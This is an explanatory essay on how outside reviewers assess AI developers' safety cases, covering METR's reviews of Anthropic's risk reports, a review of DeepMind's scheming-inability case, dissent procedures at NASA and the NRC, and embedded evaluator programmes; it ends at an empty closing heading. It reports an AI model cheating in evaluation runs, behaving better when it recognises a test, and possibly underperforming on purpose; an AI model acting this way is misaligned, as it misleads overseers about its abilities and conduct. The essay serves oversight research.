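In about five pages of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR reviewed those pages from 6 March to 27 April and published its review in May.

Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields, because its staff understand AI research best. It reasoned that if Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level AI researcher, the risk from automated research in general was low. Its models now score so high on most of its older tests of autonomous work that those tests can no longer show that a model falls short. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

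The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Eleven people chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Three thought it likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

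According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic showed the reviewers the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations, an internal review of the report, and some results from its monitoring for signs that its research was speeding up. The reviewers did not see the follow-up conversations themselves.

METR's most serious complaint about the survey was that its answer options were too coarse. Someone who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 49%. All 16 people could have chosen "unlikely" while thinking the chance was 40%, which would hardly support a claim of very low risk. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

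METR also doubted that staff could answer well, because its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's judgements about AI's effects on their own work. The survey's wording may have made the answers even less reliable. The survey named the threshold in its title, stated in its opening that staff's answers would help rule it in or out, and asked, in the table containing the main question, about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

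METR was less concerned about the follow-up conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it noted that people might feel freer to report a danger in a survey than in a conversation. But even a neutral follow-up can mislead if it covers only the worried respondents. Suppose that two of the five and two of the other eleven had misread the question. Questioning only the five would correct the mistakes that made Anthropic's model look dangerous but not the ones that made it look safe.

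METR considered the small sample another minor issue. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers thought the model could already do the job, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶).

Two of METR's objections would stand even if the survey had been excellent. The first is that AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it, for example by doing the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction. A survey about replacing a researcher completely does not rule that out. The second is that Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would become automatable before dangerous research in other fields. METR thought this was probably true, but said it lacked the expertise in fields such as biology and cybersecurity to investigate it in depth. METR's dependence on other specialists is as opaque on that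 point as the safety team's.

### The missing answer

One of the five worried respondents never directly said that the chance was below 50%. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Even if that is true, the response does not count as an answer below 50%. An accurate summary would have said that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer. METR (2026) called the miscount a significant issue with how Anthropic had presented its evidence.

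The difference between 15 and 16 is small, but the missing answer belonged to one of the few people who had initially seen a danger. Readers of the risk report could not have known that this person's view was unresolved.

METR had also repeated the mistake. In a March review of another Anthropic report that used the same survey, it wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. It corrected this in its later review, after Anthropic gave it more detail about the follow-up. Outside reviewers who see only a developer's summary can easily repeat its errors, and a reader who finds the same claim in both places may wrongly take the second as confirmation.

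On 27 April METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review. In the original, METR assessed the risk report as it stood. In the updated version, it assumed that Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and would describe the improvements to the model's software as "modest", as the survey had. METR recommended that readers use the original. In a May post it described these corrections as expected, and it is unclear whether Anthropic has since made them. They would address only two of METR's objections and leave others unresolved, such as the uncertainty over whether a respondent who ticked "unlikely" meant 1% or 49%.

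### Rejecting the argument and accepting the conclusion

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the risk report. But METR had also tested the model itself, and by April the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model substantially automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's private material helped, though METR thought it insufficient without this outside evidence.

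METR gave separate ratings for Anthropic's reasoning and for its own agreement with each claim. These ratings come from the updated review, so those in the information column depend on Anthropic correcting the survey result.

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research in key fields and is not very close to doing so | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
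| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| It would still be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not rated | Yes |
| Anthropic will need fuller reports if it becomes less sure of what the model cannot do | Sufficient | Not rated | Yes |

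The second row shows the weak step in the argument. METR accepts that the model cannot automate research and that the risk is very low, but is not sure that the second claim follows from the first.

Some invented figures show how this can be reasonable. Suppose METR began 90% confident (odds of 9 to 1) that the model could not automate research, and the survey barely changed this. Suppose too that if the model had the ability, there would be an 80% chance of a credible public report within a few months. The absence of any report is then five times as likely if the model lacks the ability, which raises the odds to 45 to 1 and confidence to about 98%.

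In the biology example, the outside reviewer might similarly write, "Your tests leave out the hands-on steps, but I think you are right, because another laboratory has tried those steps with novices and they failed." If the safety team recorded this as an objection and multiplied its odds by a quarter, it would become less confident when it should become more confident. If it recorded only that she agreed, the faulty tests would stay in the safety case. The team should keep the conclusion, cite the other laboratory's results and note what is wrong with its own tests. Dang would let the two sides keep their different reasons, but anyone relying on them needs to know whose reasons actually support the conclusion.

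The people who decided to release Opus 4.6 had the survey and other internal evidence, but they could not have had evidence from months of public use. METR's agreement in May therefore does not show that Anthropic's argument was good enough for a decision in February. It also does not extend to later models, since both the risk report's claim and METR's review exclude Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic developed after Opus 4.6.

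### The same survey in a second report

The review in which METR repeated the mistake was of Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, meaning act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic called this risk very low but not negligible. It examined eight ways such harm might come about and made four general claims about the model's goals and abilities.

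For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft review by Anthropic's internal team, and asked more than two dozen questions. METR agreed with the report's overall conclusion but had two major objections.

One of METR's concerns was that many of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6's behaviour used artificial scenarios. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how often this happened or how much difference it made. METR also knew of several kinds of bad behaviour by the model. While measuring the models' capabilities, for example, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR thought Anthropic's assessment might have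 missed other problems of similar severity.

METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. The main evidence was again the survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had offered the sabotage report as a backup to its judgement about automated research, but both relied on that survey, so the backup was less independent than it seemed.

Anthropic answered some criticisms by revising the report and others in private. After the revision, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, but both major objections remained. The private answers are harder for an outsider to weigh. For example, METR downgraded one objection after learning that an automated check of the model's training tasks had failed on 4% of them, and that Anthropic staff had reviewed those tasks and found them no more worrying than the rest. Anthropic also disclosed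 that one of its experiments had methodological faults and had probably overstated a worrying ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults.

As in the review of automated research, METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use, in this case for some weeks, without major incidents. This record is weaker evidence about sabotage than about automated research, because sabotage might go unnoticed for a long time, whereas a company whose AI had taken over its research would have every reason to say so.

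### An inside team and an outside team

Anthropic had tried this kind of review in 2025, with a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic (2025) described the report as practice for future models, and no decision under its safety policy depended on it. The company asked METR and its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments, to review the report.

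In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) name Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger as the internal reviewers and report that both review teams endorsed the assessment of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. The reviews led Anthropic to substantially revise its account of the possible dangers, and supported changes to how it trains its models.

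The internal team had better access than METR. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the pilot, the team had all the information that the report's writers had, checked their facts and reanalysed many of the results. It disagreed with some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion. METR saw the unredacted report and could request information from many parts of the company, but it could not check everything it was told. For instance, it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into training Opus 4 than earlier models.

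METR had other ways to find errors. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR listed the assumptions that its own assessment would need and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but managed to interview only one. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that employee's beliefs and Anthropic's answers. One interview is a limited check on a large company, but the list of assumptions proved more useful.

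One of those assumptions concerned the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If a developer rewards a model for how this reasoning looks, the reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Anthropic first told METR that it had put only negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic went back to its own records, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

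Bowman and colleagues describe the two teams' doubts together, so readers can learn less from the published accounts about what the internal team found on its own, and can't conclude that METR found more. But something similar happened with the survey in 2026. METR received an internal review along with the survey material, yet the wrong summary was still in Anthropic's published report. The internal reviewers may not have noticed it, or they may have thought it harmless. Colleagues who know roughly what a person meant can easily fill in an answer the person never gave, whereas an outsider has to ask.

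During the revisions, METR's list of objections shrank from 17 minor and six significant issues to nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic said they did not endorse every concern and could have settled some disagreements with more time, but preferred to publish without waiting.

*Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, an outside commentary, describes the conclusion as unsurprising and the exercise as valuable mainly as a precedent. This seems right, because when nearly everyone already expects a model to be safe, agreement from two more teams adds little confidence. The reviews were more useful for exposing weak arguments that Anthropic might otherwise have relied on for a more dangerous model.

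### Six outsiders and Google DeepMind's safety case

METR worked closely with the developer it was reviewing. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) reports what a team could do with almost no inside access. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

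The claim, from 2025, was that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind's argument had three steps:

1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need both a basic awareness of its own situation and a talent for acting unnoticed that matched the best humans'.
2. In DeepMind's tests, the model lacked at least one of these abilities.
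3. The model therefore could not cause severe harm by scheming.

This argument has a backup, because the lack of either ability would be enough to rule out severe harm. As in the biology example, two independent findings at 95% would give 99.75% confidence that at least one was right. But that helps only if the first step is right and severe harm does require both abilities. If there were a 20% chance that it required neither, the argument would support its conclusion with only about 80% confidence (0.80 × 0.9975), however good the tests were.

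The six reviewers, who knew about safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They used Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. The team then checked the logic, worked out for itself how a model might cause harm and weighed the evidence. It also wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case was inadequate. Many of the problems the team later developed in detail were already on the members' first lists, which suggests that experienced people can find many of a case's problems in a short independent reading.

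The reviewers' simplest objection was that DeepMind had left important terms undefined. They could not tell what counted as severe harm, so they defined it as losses above a billion dollars, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it only as research. The reviewers judged it by the standards for a release decision, which may be stricter than those its writers meant it to meet.

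The reviewers then challenged the first step of the argument. DeepMind had cited two sources as evidence of expert consensus that a model would need situational awareness, but the reviewers found that they supported only the weaker claim that such awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. DeepMind had also cited "threat modelling and examples" for its claim that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. According to the reviewers, this amounted to a short comparison with human employees.

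The reviewers gave two counterexamples to that claim, both accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the UK economy alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The CrowdStrike crash is a good counterexample because one change that passed ordinary checks did severe damage without anyone hiding anything. Knight Capital's loss, however, was well below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. DeepMind could also reply that accidents are not scheming, but it would then have to narrow its claim about what people under oversight can do.

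The reviewers asked whether each test result was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. The odds calculations for the safety team use the same comparison. The reviewers declined to publish numbers because the estimates would have been very subjective and the tests overlapped. They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked the two abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use. The biology sub-team's written tests have the same limitation.

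The remaining counter-cases concerned human oversight, which DeepMind had not described in enough detail to assess, and the decision to rely only on tests of the model. In aviation and nuclear power, companies must also show that their organisation and working methods are safe.

Some of these demands are too strong. The reviewers criticised DeepMind for not proving that Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't deliberately underperforming on the tests. Nobody in the field can prove that, so it would have been fairer to ask for evidence. They also counted departures from their preferred format for safety cases as faults. But they acknowledged that the gaps reflected the state of the field, and they praised DeepMind for publishing the case at all. They concluded that the published argument fell short of what a release decision would need, but not that the model was dangerous.

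They suggest that reviewers estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once a developer has dealt with the doubts it can, before they read the developer's estimate. This advice is useful well beyond this case. Suppose the outside biologist sees the sub-team's 95% and then says 90%. The safety team cannot tell how much of her figure comes from the tests and how much from the number she had read. Her agreement is stronger evidence if she writes down 90% before seeing the sub-team's figure. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues give similar advice about finding the weakest parts of a case.

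They could not properly test the advice on residual risk, because DeepMind had listed some weaknesses in its argument without estimating how much risk they left. METR began its reviews with reports or drafts that already gave Anthropic's conclusion. METR's agreement that the risk was "very low" would be stronger evidence if it had recorded its own rating before reading Anthropic's, though Anthropic's wording did not necessarily sway it.

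The DeepMind reviewers were biased in the other direction, because they set out to show that the system was unsafe. That is a sensible way to offset the optimism of people who write safety cases, but it means that the number of objections is a poor guide to how safe the system is, and each one is better judged on its merits.

### A biology finding judged from outside

The closest real parallel to the sub-team's finding concerns a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to make a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* considers only the public evidence. It agrees that the model probably falls below this threshold but, like METR, finds the evidence less convincing than Anthropic does.

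The reviewers point out that most of the finding rests on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. They also suspect that one automated test was unfair to the model. Human participants had up to two or three hours, while the model had a two-hour limit on its use of tools and an allowance of a million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The reviewers estimate that the people had between two and ten times the model's resources. At their own prices of $50 for the tokens and $150 to $250 an hour for a scientist, the people had between six and 15 times as much, not counting the computer time that the model also received. Money is a crude measure of effort, so a better check would be to give the model a larger allowance and see whether its score rises, which the reviewers also recommend.

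The reviewers' strongest complaint is that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of these risks, although it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to assess for other dangers. Reviewers who have only public documents can tell that there were few experts, but not whether those experts disagreed.

### Which objections met the conditions for an override

The six conditions for overriding a sub-team give different results for METR's three reviews and the review of DeepMind's case.

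| Condition | Automated research, 2026 | Opus 4.6 sabotage, 2026 | Pilot, 2025 | DeepMind's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed premise | Yes. The survey was the main evidence | Yes, for some of the eight routes to harm | Partly. METR thought the conclusion survived | Yes. The whole argument needed the first step |
| Skill and access | Yes for AI research, but not for other fields | Yes, including the removed passages | Yes, but METR could not verify every answer | Relevant skills, but mostly public documents |
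| Independence | Yes, though Anthropic could veto publication | Yes, with the same veto | Yes, though Anthropic checked the review for confidential material | Yes |
| Checkable fault | Yes. Anthropic could ask for exact percentages | Yes. Anthropic could study how recognising a test changes behaviour | Yes. One check changed the report | Yes. DeepMind could define its terms and support the first step |
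| Fair chance to answer | Yes. Most objections remained | Yes. Some objections remained | Yes. Anthropic answered many | Only comments on a draft |
| Cost | Low by May, given the other evidence | Low by March, for similar reasons | No decision depended on the report | Unclear what decision depended on it |

Anthropic's veto weakens the evidence from METR's 2026 reviews a little, since a developer could in principle suppress the worst reviews. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the reports, so people would probably have noticed if a review had never appeared. METR reworded one minor point in the sabotage review to protect confidential information and made no such changes to the other two.

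None of these reviews justified adopting the opposite of the developer's conclusion. The case for an override was strongest for the automated research argument as it stood in February. Under the invented figures from the biology example, a team should hold back a release if there is more than a 10% chance that the finding is wrong. However many people answer "less than 50%", their answers can't show that the chance is below 10%. A team that had only the survey should therefore have stopped acting on the finding until it had better evidence. By May, METR's tests and the months of public use had provided that evidence, and the team could have used the finding again without relying on the survey.

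The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in its next risk report, published on 14 August. This does not show that METR was wrong in the spring, because the new report covers the period up to mid-July and includes an unreleased model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote about it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A safety team that still cited METR's agreement at that point would have been relying on a review of an older model.

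## How to arrange reviews so that dissent counts

METR found the missing survey answer because Anthropic let it ask for details, and readers learned of it because METR could publish its review. A developer that allowed neither could have left its summary uncorrected. A company should settle reviewers' access to details and right to publish before anyone objects, because once a dispute begins, everyone can see which rule would suit them.

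Suppose the outside biologist's letter arrives ten days before the planned release, and the company has no rules for handling it. A manager who wants to release the model may sincerely decide that the biologist has the wrong training, that the raw results are too sensitive to show her and that the sub-team is too busy to reply this month, while a manager who wants a delay may sincerely decide the opposite. If the company had chosen its rules in the spring, neither manager would have known whom the rules would favour.

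The rules for the biology finding might look like this:

| Question | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Who may object? | Any employee, and three outside biologists whom the company chose in advance |
| What may they see? | The tasks, the scoring guide and the raw results. The company records every refusal |
| Who must answer, and by when? | The head of the sub-team, in writing, within ten working days |
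| What happens if no answer comes? | The safety team stops using the finding |
| Who judges the answer? | A biologist outside the sub-team whom both sides accepted beforehand |
| Who decides on the release? | The company's leadership, after reading the objection and the answer |
| What does the company publish? | The finding and every unresolved objection, without details that would help an attacker |

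The fourth rule is easy to forget, but a deadline has no force without it. The rule should apply only to objections that meet the conditions for an override.

### Publishing the minority's reasons

When a scientific group can't agree, Dang thinks it should publish a minority report beside the majority's. Consensus can hide disagreement, as in one of her examples, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's fourth assessment. Its scientists could not agree how much melting polar ice sheets would add to sea-level rise, so they left that contribution out, and the sea then rose well beyond their projection. A biology sub-team whose members disagree about the hands-on steps could likewise leave them out of its finding. Readers would then see 95% confidence in a finding that omits the disputed steps.

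Dang compares her proposal to the US Supreme Court, where judges publish dissents along with the majority opinion. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that an impressive dissent was the best way to make the author of a majority opinion refine it. Dang also cites the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, who expects the mere possibility of a public dissent to discourage committees from overstating their certainty. If Pamuk is right, allowing minority reports could help even groups that never write one.

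Two scientific precedents suggest that the practice is at least workable. The Many Smiles Collaboration, which began in 2019, brought together 21 laboratories to test whether facial expressions influence emotions. It deliberately included supporters and critics of the idea, who agreed at the start that anyone with a substantial dissent could publish it as a supplement. After collecting data from nearly 4,000 people, they addressed every disagreement in the main paper. The US National Institutes of Health ran expert panels on disputed medical questions from 1977 to 2013 and also allowed minority reports. The panels produced more than 160 consensus reports and only three minority reports.

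Dang uses these cases to answer the worry that groups would produce too many dissents, and they do answer it. But a dissent rate below 2% could mean either that the panels nearly always agreed or that members with doubts preferred to keep quiet, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

Another worry is that public dissent would divide a group. Dang replies that a scientist who rejects the majority's view currently has to take her name off the paper or leave, which is more divisive. Members of Many Smiles reported that the plan for dissent made them more confident they would get credit for their work whatever happened. Dang is less worried about fringe views, because a group whose members respond to reasons can work out together which objections are legitimate. That reply depends on the group having chosen its members well.

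She is more concerned about capture by powerful interests, such as an industry that pays for dissent. She wants authors to sign both reports so that readers can find out who they are and whom they work for. She admits that this may not be enough, and that minority reports suit only communities that special interests have not already captured.

Both points cause problems inside a company. A signature reveals an outside critic's interests, but it also identifies a junior biologist to the manager who decides her promotion. The company could show her name to the board and leave it out of the published version. The condition about capture is harder to meet, because everyone on the sub-team has the same employer. A minority report can show the range of opinion inside the company, but there won't be one if nobody there doubts the finding.

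### Real doubters and appointed ones

A company whose staff all agree could appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the group's view. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey compared this technique with real disagreement in a study of 201 employees and managers from business and industry.

Each participant first chose between two options in a business case. The researchers then formed some groups whose members had made the same choice and others whose members had chosen differently. Half the groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The groups could then ask for more information, some supporting their preferred option and some opposing it.

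In the 2002 experiment, groups whose members agreed tended to ask for information that supported their view. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. This fits the later pilot-hiring experiment and is compatible with the reviews that favoured devil's advocates, since a devil's advocate can help even if real disagreement helps more. But the 2002 experiment measured which information people wanted, and a group can read balanced information and still decide badly.

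One plausible explanation is that colleagues discount an objection when they know the critic was told to object. An appointed critic may also stop once she has done what the job requires, whereas someone who believes the tests are inadequate will keep asking about them.

The safety team can use this when it picks the internal challengers that Barrett and colleagues recommend. Before any discussion, it could ask each biologist in the company to write down a confidence figure privately. If four biologists write 95%, 95%, 90% and 60%, the one who wrote 60% should be the challenger. If all four write 95%, a devil's advocate is better than no challenger, but a sceptic from outside the company would probably be better still.

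### How NASA and a nuclear regulator handle dissent

NASA strengthened its rules on dissent after it lost the space shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven in 2003. Foam had struck the wing during launch, and engineers could not get managers to obtain pictures of the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA would normally have asked for proof that it was safe.

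Under NASA's requirements for managing space flight projects, a serious disagreement now goes through these steps:

1. After a full discussion, each person may agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent.
2. The two sides write a joint document with the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, and their recommendations. If time is short, they present the same material orally.
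3. They send it to the next level of management and notify the level above that.
4. The manager gives the dissenter a decision in writing, which becomes part of the project's record.
5. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied may appeal, if necessary as far as the head of NASA.

The joint document is the most useful part for a safety team. The sub-team and the reviewer would have to find out whether they disagree about the tests or only about the meaning of "novice" before they could write down the facts they share.

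A June 2006 decision, made while NASA was still developing these rules, shows what a recorded dissent can and can't do. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off its fuel tank. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and they did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

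The safe return is weak evidence of who was right. If the foam had a 1 in 100 chance of destroying the shuttle, the crew would still have come home 99 times out of 100. But everyone knew what the two men thought, and who had decided otherwise and why, which was not the case with Columbia.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors, has a slower procedure. Its Differing Professional Opinion programme lets employees challenge a position that the agency has already adopted:

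1. The employee tries to settle the matter informally, then submits a written opinion.
2. The programme's manager checks that it qualifies.
3. A senior manager sets up a panel, normally of three people who did not work on the disputed decision. One comes from a list of names that the employee suggests.
4. The panel agrees with the employee on a statement of the concerns, investigates them and reports.
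5. The senior manager decides, with the panel's report as advice.
6. The employee may appeal to the NRC's top staff official.
7. The NRC publishes a summary, and can release the whole file if the employee wants it to.

In 2013 Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the programme to argue that the plant should stop operating until its owner showed it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The panel disagreed with him, and in 2014 the NRC rejected his appeal and released the file. Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, had more success with his objections to how the agency dealt with cracked tubes in steam generators. In 2001, about ten years after he first raised his concerns, a group from the NRC's independent advisory committee found the existing approach acceptable but thought several of his points needed more work.

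These cases show that an employee can lose and still leave a record that outsiders can read, and that a careful procedure can take a long time. They can't show how often the programme catches mistakes. The NRC forbids retaliation, but some employees who have used its dissent procedures say their careers suffered.

A company could combine the two procedures. NASA's joint document would suit an objection that arrives ten days before a release, and the NRC's idea of letting the dissenter suggest a panel member would make a longer investigation fairer. However, both procedures are mainly for people inside the organisation, so the outside biologist would need someone to give her access to them.

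### Employee-level access, from pledge to practice

In September 2026 two AI developers promised to give outsiders much more access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly made a similar pledge and said that its evaluators would have "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

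The same month, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first evaluator. Faculty is to test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, including being able to observe training and speak with staff.

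Anthropic itself is paying for Accenture's work. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic said no settled system for funding or reporting existed and that money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". Accenture has also run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess, and this arrangement plainly does not meet that standard. Accenture still has Anthropic's business to lose, though it could survive the loss more easily than a small evaluator could.

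Anthropic has also been discussing pilots with METR and other non-profits, which would use their own money. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and NPR reports that it prompted concern in the field and calls for regulation. The trouble this caused Anthropic is some evidence that the reviewers could speak freely.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

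OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, before it had announced any agreements with embedded evaluators. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders. He feared the company would cut corners on safety as a result. OpenAI disputed this account. It said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was completing contracts with them.

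The two accounts may overlap, because a message to an evaluator could also break a confidentiality rule. These statements don't show what the employees shared or whether the rules allowed it. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in confidentiality, since its methods would be valuable to rivals.

Even justified dismissals can discourage people from speaking. Suppose ten employees each know about a serious fault in a safety test, and each independently has a 30% chance of telling an evaluator. The chance that at least one tells the evaluator is 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If fear cuts each person's chance to 5%, the chance that the evaluator hears from anyone falls to 40%. An evaluator who hears nothing should be much less reassured in the second case.

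A company can reduce this problem with a written rule that lists the subjects employees may discuss with evaluators without permission and identifies who answers questions about the rest. Such a rule would protect trade secrets better than a vague duty of confidentiality, and it would give employees who followed it a defence.

### What the November agreements allow

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, Transluce is a non-profit that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire tries to understand models by examining their internal workings.

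Apollo Research had already argued for this kind of access. Developers usually give outsiders a nearly finished model to test, which Apollo considers insufficient for detecting scheming. It wants outsiders to examine earlier versions of the model, the data and rewards that shaped it, and the developer's response to warning signs. Its conflict-of-interest rules also bar staff from working on evaluations of any developer in which they have a financial interest. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo considers it essential that evaluators can publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work, a right it calls "meta-transparency".

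Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in detail. Apollo's terms appear in its announcement, in statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| Term | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Six weeks, from early December | Four months, with a team of six |
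| Question | Do OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and similar behaviour? | Do models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or control? |
| Access | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with their raw reasoning, plus selected tests and records | Selected models and earlier versions, some unreleased, plus training data and monitoring records |
| Refusals | Transluce may ask for more, and OpenAI decides | OpenAI may refuse for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because the data look bad |
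| Redactions | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Other limits on publishing | No results about internal-only models | Nothing from talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Explaining the limits | May report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions | May explain how redactions and refusals to confirm statements affect its conclusions |

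Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve each member of the team. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also receive the unredacted report.

The other two agreements are less specific. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which is training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access. METR and OpenAI also plan a second assessment of how well OpenAI monitors its models. Goodfire will help to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which is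 a fair description because the work is mainly for the people being reviewed.

Critics say all this falls well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks employees help evaluators notice what they have missed. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

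Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has a say over the assessors' teams, access and conversations. It also cites a footnote in which OpenAI admits that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI and so has an interest in the matter, but readers can check the footnote themselves.

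OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can ask the company to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it has no reason to understate what it negotiated. OpenAI presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, which commits them to less than the pledge. But the reviews still have value, even if the promise was broken or postponed. Mowshowitz welcomes them and thinks the four organisations are good choices,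 though he still holds that OpenAI has not done what Altman said it would. Transluce expects broader access in a second assessment in early 2027, but the details are not final.

### What closeness adds and what it costs

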